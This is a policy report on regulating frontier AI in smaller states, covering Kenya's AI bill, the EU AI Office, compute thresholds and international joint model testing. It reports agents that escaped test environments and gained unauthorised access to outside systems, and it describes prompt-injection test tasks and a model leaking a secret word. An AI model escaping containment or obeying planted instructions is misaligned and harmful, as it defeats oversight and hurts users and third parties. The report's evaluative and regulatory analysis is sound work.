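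A separate AI office could leave companies answering to two regulators about the same product. Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* warns of duplicate and potentially conflicting compliance requirements, and Oraro also sees overlaps with the technology and cybersecurity regulators. CIPIT asks whether an existing body, such as the data protection office, could take on the job.

Kenya's existing data protection commissioner could take on much of the proposed AI commissioner's work, but its powers cover only personal data. A program that gives farmers bad planting advice may not use any. Banking and health regulators could cover products in their own sectors, although they would need technical help.

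Clause 14 of the bill lets the AI commissioner delegate any power to a regulator established by an Act of Parliament. This seems to offer a compromise, but Kenya would still need a commissioner first. To do without one, Parliament would have to give the powers directly to the existing regulators.

Housing the commissioner in an existing office would save less than it appears to. About 22 of the 60 staff in the estimate above are managers, support staff and people on public programmes, and an existing office could avoid hiring many of them. The other 38 would still have just as many systems to check. Even so, a small AI team inside the data protection office, lending its engineers to other regulators, looks like a better start for Kenya than a new institution. It could begin with an existing complaints system and law, and Parliament could make it independent later if the workload justified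 it.

### Training records that local companies don't have

Many Kenyan AI companies don't train their own models. Ngugi describes start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, healthcare, lending and education. This creates a problem with clause 26(1)(d), which requires a provider or deployer of a high-risk system to keep records of its input data, "training datasets", outputs and performance for at least five years. The objection is that a local company can't document how someone else trained a model. The accounting firm EY (2026) counts the high-risk duties among the bill's most challenging.

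Suppose a company in Kisumu downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on 20,000 patient messages in Swahili and Dholuo. It sells the result to clinics under its own name, as a tool that selects the patients who need to see a nurse first. This makes the company the provider, and healthcare is one of the high-risk sectors.

The company can log what patients write and what the tool answers, and it can test the tool and keep the scores. It can also keep a record of its own 20,000 messages, but it has no record of the vast amount of text used to train the original model, because the foreign developer hasn't published one. The objection is therefore right only about that text, which is part of one of the four items.

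Whether the company is breaking the rule depends on whether "training datasets" means the data the company itself used or everything that went into the model. The bill doesn't settle this. The clinic has a bigger problem, because the duty applies to a "provider or deployer" and the clinic may not know which model it is using.

The gap would not lead to a prison sentence, because a breach of clause 26(1)(d) isn't among the offences in clause 35. The commissioner could still issue an enforcement notice, and perhaps impose an administrative fine if the regulations allowed it. A start-up would not want to have to explain either one to potential investors.

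The missing records also matter less than the ones the company can keep. The commissioner mainly needs to know how often the tool sends an urgent patient to the back of the queue, and test results on Kenyan messages would show that. A summary of the original data would still be useful, for instance to show whether the model was trained on any Dholuo.

Nobody seems to have published an amendment that would move the duty to the foreign developer, but the change could be fairly short. Clause 26(1)(d) could limit the local company's duty to "datasets that the provider used to train or adapt the system". A new subclause could read: "A person who develops a model and makes it available in Kenya shall give providers who build on it, and the Commissioner on request, a written summary of its training data, test results and known limitations." The developer of an open-weight model could comply by publishing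 the summary with the weights.

The bill would need to define "model" for this to work. It should also protect a local provider that asks for the summary and gets no reply. Otherwise, the provider could receive an enforcement notice because a foreign developer refused to cooperate. Compliance would cost very little for a developer that already prepares such documents for European customers. But the amendment only creates a legal duty, and Kenya would still need some leverage to make a foreign company obey it.

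### Is it too early to legislate?

The case for waiting comes from several critics, who don't all make the same argument. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Kenya has too few people who can assess AI systems.
2. A law written now would mostly copy rules designed for richer countries.
3. The costs would fall mainly on local companies.
4. Waiting would do less harm than passing such a law.

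If all four are true, Kenya should wait.

The shortage of experts limits what a law can require more than it weakens the case for having one. Lawyers, nurses or bank examiners could do most of the work in the table above with some technical help. A country with five good machine learning engineers could have them test the five most worrying systems each year. Without legal powers, those engineers might not get access to the systems at all, which was the problem in Ethiopia.

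There is plenty of evidence that the bill copies other laws. The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* lists alignment with the EU's AI Act among the bill's aims. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, argues that Kenya risks importing regulatory burdens from far more advanced economies. Clause 22 lets "the Data Commissioner" decide what some of the AI office's reserve funds are for, which looks like a leftover from Kenya's own data protection law.

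Copying EU rules can help companies that sell in both Europe and Kenya, which would rather fill in one set of forms. But the copied duties are unworkable without the necessary staff and technical standards. The clearest example is the bill's risk tiers. The EU spent years working out which systems belong in each tier, and Kenya would leave that work to a commissioner who hasn't been hired.

The burden on local companies is the best reason to reject this particular bill. Nyongesa gives the example of a university student who launches a small digital project and becomes subject to rules meant for billion-dollar companies. This is quite possible under clause 28, which requires all providers and deployers, whatever the risk, to disclose a system's purpose, its limitations and how they deal with bias. A paragraph on a website might be enough, but omitting it could mean a six-month prison sentence.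 Afriwise calls the universal duty arguably disproportionate. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* adds that the high-risk rules could also be hard on emerging companies.

A fine of five million shillings could bankrupt the student's business but would barely affect a frontier developer. Parliament could exempt small, low-risk projects and scale fines to a company's size. Scaled fines would probably look harsher, though, and the committee already disliked the penalties.

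The lack of rules also harms local people. Kenyans turned down for a job or a loan by an algorithm need somebody to hold responsible, and Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must remain accountable for such decisions. Some senators are also concerned that the lack of a comprehensive framework may hold back innovation by local start-ups, according to a motion in Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026) for 26 March. The motion sought a policy from the ministry rather than a law, which fits the committee's view that the policy should come first.

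Kenya loses less by waiting for the policy than a country with no data protection law would, because its data protection commissioner can already act on automated lending or hiring. The loss grows with every year the policy is late, and policies are often late, as happened in South Africa. CIPIT also wants the policy to come first, arguing that it would give the law a foundation. This is reasonable if the policy has a deadline.

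The argument holds against the bill as drafted but not against AI legislation in general. In the meantime, Kenya could pass a much smaller law with a short list of high-risk systems, a duty to register them and a power to order tests. The data protection office could administer it.

### What the bill could do about a frontier model

The bill's duties on providers are demanding, but they concern systems, and the bill doesn't define a model or even an "artificial intelligence system".

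A foreign developer that offers a chatbot to Kenyans under its own name would probably count as a provider. The commissioner could then classify the chatbot, demand safety test results and require an annual report if it was high-risk. If the developer only sold API access to Kenyan companies, it could argue that it supplied a component and not a system. The commissioner could also order a Kenyan bank to stop using a product built on the model, and this order would be much easier to enforce than one against the foreign developer because the bank has branches in Nairobi.

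The commissioner would have far less control over the model's development. The bill has no compute threshold, and developers wouldn't have to tell Kenya before releasing a new model. No clause specifically requires reports of serious incidents or tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. The commissioner could ask about such things but might not hear about them in time.

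In the University of Nairobi briefing paper *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, Latif (2026) suggests that the bill addresses the harm that AI can do to a person but not to a country. This is a fair description in the case of an attack on Kenya's power grid using a foreign model. Police could look for the attacker under other laws, but the AI commissioner would have no particular role.

If a developer in San Francisco ignored the commissioner's demand for test results, this could count as obstruction, which carries a maximum fine of one million shillings, or about $7,800. The commissioner's right to enter premises is useless if the company has none in Kenya. A ban on an open-weight model would apply to people who deployed or operated it in the country, but it couldn't remove the copies on their laptops.

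Clause 11 lets the office work with international bodies, and Kenya already takes part in international model testing. The commissioner could learn things from that testing that writing to AI companies in San Francisco would not reveal. But the bill doesn't explain how the office could use another country's test results in its own decisions, so a company facing a ban based on them would have an obvious ground for appeal.

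## The EU's compute threshold and its central AI Office

Unlike Kenya's bill, the EU's AI Act has a rule for picking out the most capable models. It places extra duties on providers of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, and the AI Office in Brussels enforces those duties for all 27 member states. Any parliament could quickly write the same threshold into its own law, but the office matters more and would be much harder to copy.

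### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate is a single multiplication:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOPs, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word.

The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per token for each parameter in use. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

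A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens has N = 2 × 10^11 and D = 3 × 10^13. Its training compute is C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is more than three times the EU's threshold but well below California's 10^26.

A larger model with N = 10^12 and D = 1.7 × 10^13 comes to 1.02 × 10^26, just above California's line. If its developer left out one token in seventeen, the total would drop to 9.6 × 10^25, below the line, and users would be very unlikely to notice the difference.

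N can be much smaller than the size a company advertises, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 200 billion per token belongs with the first example, not the second.

The formula also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. The EU counts the total compute across training stages. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOPs is under the EU's 10^25 threshold, but another 20% for reinforcement learning would put it over, at 1.08 × 10^25.

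### What happens above 10^25

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will.

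The provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The threshold is only an initial test for systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no such risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and it can change the threshold.

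The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Those measures can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

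Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta had not signed, so it has to show compliance another way.

### One office for 27 countries

Malta has a little over half a million people. If each member state had to supervise frontier models itself, Malta would need staff who could design a test for cyberattack capabilities, and it would have to compete with Germany to hire them. A frontier developer might also decide that the Maltese market was not worth the paperwork.

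The Act avoids this by giving the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission exercises this power through the AI Office, which it created by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). A small member state such as Malta therefore doesn't have to evaluate models itself. The European Medicines Agency pools expertise on medicines in a similar way. A developer that ignores the AI Office risks losing access to a market of about 450 million people.

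EU member states pool their oversight through the AI Office, whose orders apply in all of them, whereas joint work between regulators often ends in a report that each government may use or ignore. The drawback is that Malta, for example, can't regulate a model's systemic risks more or less strictly than the AI Office does.

National authorities still supervise most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. If an authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help getting that information. An inspector in Vietnam has no equivalent office to ask for information about an American model.

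Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, and many missed the deadline, including Germany, France and Poland. None of the three is short of civil servants, so the delays probably had more to do with deciding which existing bodies should do the work and passing the laws to appoint them.

The lateness has done less harm than it might have, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems that these authorities will enforce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the postponement doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Office could therefore start supervising models even where national authorities were not ready to supervise systems.

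### Is the AI Office big enough?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave similar figures in a parliamentary reply. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes her as saying that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps.

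Pooling greatly reduces the number of specialists needed. If each of the 27 member states built a safety team of 38, they would need 1,026 people, which is probably more than they could find. But the two most relevant teams have 72 people between them, which is not many for supervising some of the richest companies in the world. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, put the number working on enforcement at about 35 and argued that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

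The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to those two teams, the total would be 110. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was also facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

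For comparison, the rough estimate for the whole office of Kenya's proposed AI commissioner was 60 people, none of whom would test frontier models. An importing state that wanted its own version of the AI Office's safety team would need more than twice the technical specialists it was already struggling to hire.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first real test involves agents that escaped during testing in the summer of 2026. One agent, running on OpenAI models, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

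In August, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already given the office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. The Commission's questions cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

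By 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

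The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But lawmakers seem to have had planned field trials in mind, and an agent that breaks out of a closed test does not fit this exception well. A company would also find it harder to use the exemption when testing a model it already sold. The compute threshold determines which models are large enough to be covered, so it has little bearing on this dispute, which is about when the duties apply.

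Even so, the AI Office has already made more progress than most regulators could. When it found that the voluntary documents contained too little information, it had the legal power to demand better ones, and both companies replied. A regulator in Lusaka that sent the same questions might have had to rely on the press release.

### Moving the threshold to an importing state

If Zambia copied the EU's rule word for word, any developer offering Zambians a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs would have to notify a Zambian regulator and evaluate the model.

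No such training takes place in Zambia. The regulator has no data centre to inspect and no electricity bill to check, so it would depend on the compute figure the developer sends. The AI Office also depends on developers' figures, but it can demand the records behind them and fine a company that supplies false information.

The regulator could partly check the training compute of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters (N), and many developers publish the number of training tokens (D). An official could then estimate the compute as C = 6ND. This would leave out reinforcement learning unless the developer published figures for that too, but it would usually be good enough to classify models far from the threshold.

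Compute is harder to estimate for closed models because the developer often publishes neither N nor D. If an outside expert can guess N to within a factor of three and D to within a factor of two, the estimate of C is uncertain by a factor of six in each direction. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model above, the range is 6 × 10^24 to about 2.2 × 10^26, which includes both the EU and California thresholds, so the regulator could not say whether the model was over either one.

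The law could reverse the burden of proof, so that a closed model from a large developer would count as above the threshold unless the developer showed otherwise. Developers could then no longer avoid classification by staying silent, and the regulator wouldn't need an expert to guess how much compute a model used.

But classifying a model doesn't make its developer do anything. If the company ignores the notice, the required evaluation doesn't happen. The EU requires foreign developers of these models to appoint a representative in the EU, and it can threaten to restrict their access to a very large market. Zambia could write both provisions into its own law, but a company that earns little there has less reason to comply.

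### Borrowing a list

Zambia could also skip the compute figure and adopt another regulator's list of models. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A Zambian law could define a frontier model as any model on that list.

If Zambia's rule applied to the models on the Commission's list, one clerk could compare the list with products on sale in Zambia. Nobody there would have to estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters and training tokens. If the Commission moved its threshold or designated a smaller model, the Zambian rule would change too, without a new law.

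Zambian law would also follow EU changes that Zambia didn't want. If the Commission raised the threshold because its own staff were overworked, models would drop out of Zambian law too. Some constitutions may not allow a foreign body to change domestic law in this way. A minister could get around that by copying the EU's list into a regulation every three months, and could add or remove models at the same time.

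A borrowed list also has gaps. The Commission supervises models on the European market, so the list would omit a Chinese model that was popular in Zambia but not offered in Europe. Any delay by the Commission in adding a new model would also delay its listing in Zambia. The minister would therefore need the power to add models that people in Zambia use.

The bigger limitation is that a list only names models. Zambia would know that the Commission considers a model risky, but it wouldn't have the evaluation results or incident reports behind the listing, which stay in Brussels.

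The list is most useful if the duties that depend on it fall on people the regulator can reach. For example, Zambia could require banks and hospitals to tell the regulator when they use a listed model and to have a plan for switching it off, which wouldn't need the developer's cooperation. If the Commission restricted the model, the regulator could, on the same day, call every bank and hospital that used it. Vietnam's regulator can't do this from its register unless providers happen to name the underlying model.

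### Does compute still track capability?

Lawmakers chose compute because it roughly indicated what a model could do and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It works less well now, for two opposite reasons.

Fixed compute thresholds catch more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. It projects the total computing power for AI, assumes that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes based on data from 2017 to 2023.

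| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOPs | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOPs | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast counts models worldwide, including some that the EU wouldn't regulate, such as those available only in China, but it leaves out companies that could become subject to the rules by modifying someone else's model. It was also made in April 2025, before anyone could see how developers would use their computing power in 2026.

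A regulator that spent 20 working days on each of 165 models would need 3,300 working days, or about 15 years of one official's time. Many of those models would be years old and far from the frontier. For example, Kumar and Manning put Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is well above the EU's threshold, even though current frontier models are much more capable.

They also tested a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year, with little growth. If each model took an official 20 days, one or two officials could handle them all. However, the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which only its developer knows for sure.

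The second problem is that very capable models can stay under the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Many used considerably less.

An Anthropic employee has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving it out can't be the explanation, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there pointed out that "most" means the largest Claude models could still be above 10^26. The statement also comes from a single company, and other developers may train larger models. But it is enough to show that a model can advance the frontier without exceeding 10^26.

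Anthropic stayed below 10^26 FLOPs even though it could afford to go higher. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOPs costs about $140 million, so the quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Presumably most of the money went to serving customers, experiments and other work that doesn't count towards any one model's total.

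Developers now need less compute to reach a given capability, mainly because training methods have improved. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOPs today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. That rate is only an illustration, but with any steady improvement, the capability associated with the law's fixed threshold will take less compute to reach over time.

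This problem is worst for thresholds of 10^26 operations, which both California and South Korea use. A new model could be among the best in the world and still fall outside the category lawmakers wrote for such models. California's law reduces the problem slightly because, according to the National Law Review, it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. A company with one such model is therefore still a frontier developer when it releases a smaller one, although duties tied to a particular frontier model wouldn't cover the smaller one.

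California's legislators partly anticipated this. The law's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. The gap they expected at small companies has appeared at one of the largest. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals including baseline standards for all AI companies.

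The EU's lower threshold has remained more useful. Kaplan's statement gives no reason to think that the leading Claude models are below 10^25 FLOPs, and the Commission could designate a model that was. But a lower threshold also covers older models. A Claude model from 2026 trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOPs would rank below Gemini Ultra by compute, so no fixed compute threshold could cover the newer model without also covering the older one.

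### Companies, users or measured capability

A law could regulate large developers instead of large models. It might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI and offers a general-purpose model in the country. Anthropic would be covered, since it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

That margin is very useful to a small regulator. Several of Anthropic's models may be so close to 10^26 that a 20% error could change whether they count as above it, but the company is clearly over $1 billion even without precise accounts. An official could draw up the list from news reports and company filings in a week. The duties would also cover every model the company makes, however efficiently it was trained, and could extend to incidents during testing.

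A company-based rule would not cover a small company with a very capable model, the case that worried California's legislators. It would also not cover anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Spending figures for private companies can be hard to find, particularly in China, and a company near the threshold could move some of its spending to an affiliate. The regulator would need the power to add a developer by name and give reasons.

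The number of users instead indicates how many local people a faulty product could affect. Zambia could apply extra duties to any AI service with at least a million monthly users there. The developer has the exact figure, but mobile operators and household surveys could provide a rough one. A user threshold would suit local harms, such as bad medical advice in Bemba, and would leave out models that hardly anyone in Zambia uses.

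A threshold based on user numbers works badly for cross-border harms, because an attacker needs only one account. It could also miss models that people use through other products. If forty Zambian apps with 50,000 users each ran on the same API, the underlying model would reach up to two million people, but none of the apps would be near a million. The law would have to count those users together, and the regulator would have to know which model each app used.

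Measured capability is the most direct option, since compute was meant to approximate it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR who wasn't sure it was the right metric but thought it "directionally much better than just compute".

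Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to a limit based on perplexity alone. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their skill at coding and science. A company could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

A small regulator couldn't check the figure anyway. It would need test texts that the developer hadn't trained on and the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models don't normally offer to customers. Without these, it would again have to rely on the developer's number.

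A country with little regulatory capacity could use the capability scores that independent groups publish for major models. Its law could cover any model within a certain distance of the highest score. This would include efficient models that fall below a compute threshold, and old models would drop out as the highest score rose. But public scores mostly reflect skills such as mathematics and coding in English. A Zambian official couldn't use them to judge whether a model gives safe advice in Bemba, and a group that lost its funding could stop publishing them.

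A regulator with three officials would probably do best to start with a short list of companies and a user threshold for products that are popular locally. Published capability scores could help a minister decide which companies to add to the list. The form could still ask for training compute, because the question is easy to ask, but no important duty should depend on the answer.

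## Joint model testing and the lack of evaluators

A borrowed list of models doesn't show how a model behaves when a nurse or a criminal uses it, and few governments employ anyone who can test this. Nine states and the EU share some of this testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose only African member is Kenya.

### What an evaluation requires

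Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new frontier model could help a criminal black out Nairobi. The regulator has to start with a threat specific enough to test, such as "someone with ordinary programming skills uses the model to break into a substation's control software" rather than "AI could attack the grid."

The regulator then needs tasks that stand in for the threat and have answers a tester can check. The network's latest joint exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used two public collections of hacking puzzles. In these puzzles, an AI agent typically has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

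Testing also requires access to the model and a computing budget. Agents work in many small steps, and developers charge for every token. Seah and colleagues found that doubling an agent's allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes for the two models they tried. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, put the price of leading closed models in early 2026 at $10 or more per million output tokens. If a regulator ran 40 tasks ten times each, at 2.5 million tokens per run, it would use a billion tokens and pay about $10,000. The real bill would probably be lower, because developers charge less for text an agent reads than for text it writes.

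Skilled testers are much harder to get than $10,000. In the same hacking tests, agents ran into bugs in the practice computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Unless someone reads the logs closely enough to notice such bugs, the model will look safer than it is. Hardly any importing state could match the resources of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), probably the best-resourced government tester, which had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

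Before the test, the regulator should also write down how it will interpret the result, including whether a model that solves 12 of the 40 puzzles counts as dangerous. France's evaluation institute advises testers with few resources to begin by asking what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the regulator couldn't restrict the model or warn anyone, whatever the score, it should spend its $10,000 on something else.

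### Three levels of access

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public app or API. These tests show how the product behaves but reveal much less about what the model could do. If the model refuses to help with an attack, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has the skill but is blocked by a safeguard. In the second case, a criminal who got around the safeguard could get the model's help.

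Testers of dangerous capabilities want a version of the model without safeguards. For a closed model, only the developer can supply one. With an open-weight model, testers can train away the refusals themselves, so a university in Nairobi could get this access without asking anybody. It would need the hardware, which Ireri and colleagues price at $40,000 to $300,000 second-hand for the largest open models and roughly $4,500 to $9,000 for mid-sized ones.

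The deepest level is access to a company's internal records, such as its training data, test results and incident logs. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The signatories want these evaluators to keep editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company and to disclose what access they had. An importing state would learn whatever the evaluators published, which could be a lot more than it learns now, but it wouldn't choose what they investigated.

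Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that even government institutes mostly depend on voluntary arrangements with developers for access to models. Kenya's membership of the network doesn't entitle it to test any developer's unreleased models.

### Who got to test Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical benefit for finding flaws was unclear.

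Anthropic had a good reason to keep the list of recipients short, since each additional one gave attackers another way to get access. But a private company chose the recipients, and it is unclear whether they included any government outside the richest countries. A government that was left out had no obvious way to demand access. Even the European Commission couldn't enforce its right to evaluate models until August.

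If the recipients fixed flaws in software that a power company in Nairobi also used, the company would get the fixes with its next update, even though it had been left out. But nobody would have checked software used only in Kenya.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A Kenyan tester could now sign up and test Claude Fable 5. But if the tester asked for help with a cyberattack, the answer might come from the weaker model, so it would be poor evidence of what Claude Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

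### The joint testing exercises

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

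According to UK AISI, the first two joint exercises took place in November 2024 and February 2025. The network published results from a third in July 2025. Kenya took part in the second and third, along with every other member except the US.

The February 2025 exercise tested conversation in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, put up to about 700 prompts per language to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. A separate cybersecurity strand had over 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

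Speakers of each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, they accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's, and no language scored more than about 10 to 15 points below English. Results in Kiswahili were much worse on attempts to override instructions, where only about half the answers were acceptable for at least one of the models. The Kenyan reviewers found a case where a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

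The third exercise tested AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

For the fraud and leak tests, each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools, such as one that pretends to send an email. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page where an attacker had hidden an instruction, such as an order to send the user's money elsewhere. The agent passed those only if it neither obeyed the attacker nor refused the user's request. The rest were harmless but easy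 to handle carelessly.

The reports describe the two agents only as Model A, which was larger and closed, and Model B, which was smaller and open-weight. These are the pass rates from human reviewers:

| Tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, English | 57% | 24% |
| All tasks, Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Openly harmful fraud requests, Kiswahili (64 tasks) | 39% | 19% |
| Openly harmful requests for sensitive information, Kiswahili (29 tasks) | 21% | 0% |
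| Fraud through a hidden instruction, Kiswahili (13 tasks) | 100% | 0% |

Both models did badly in both languages, but the gap between English and Kiswahili is less certain. For Model A, the gap is about ten tasks out of 156 in a single run, so it could easily be due to chance. The pass rate also reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail if it couldn't complete a harmless task.

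The perfect Kiswahili score in the last row is suspicious. Japanese reviewers scored what seems to be the same model on the same 13 tasks in English and passed it on only four. The model is unlikely to have been three times as safe in Kiswahili. Either the two sets of reviewers used different standards, or the agent was too weak in Kiswahili to follow the attacker's instruction. The Canadian team suspected the second explanation for similar results in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at it. A regulator that relied on a single test of a model could be badly misled.

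Software couldn't replace the reviewers either. Seah and colleagues also had two language models grade the agents, and in Kiswahili these disagreed with the humans on about 38% and 42% of the tasks. Somebody who speaks the language therefore has to read the transcripts, but the job is small enough for one person. Testing two models on 156 tasks each produces 312 transcripts, which would take about two weeks to read at 15 minutes each.

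### What Kenya contributed

Kenya's team reviewed the Kiswahili results in both exercises and wrote the analysis. For the third exercise, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents would use. The other teams then ran these Kenyan tasks in their own languages. Singapore's team, which handled Hindi, had to replace M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, with the more familiar Airtel Money.

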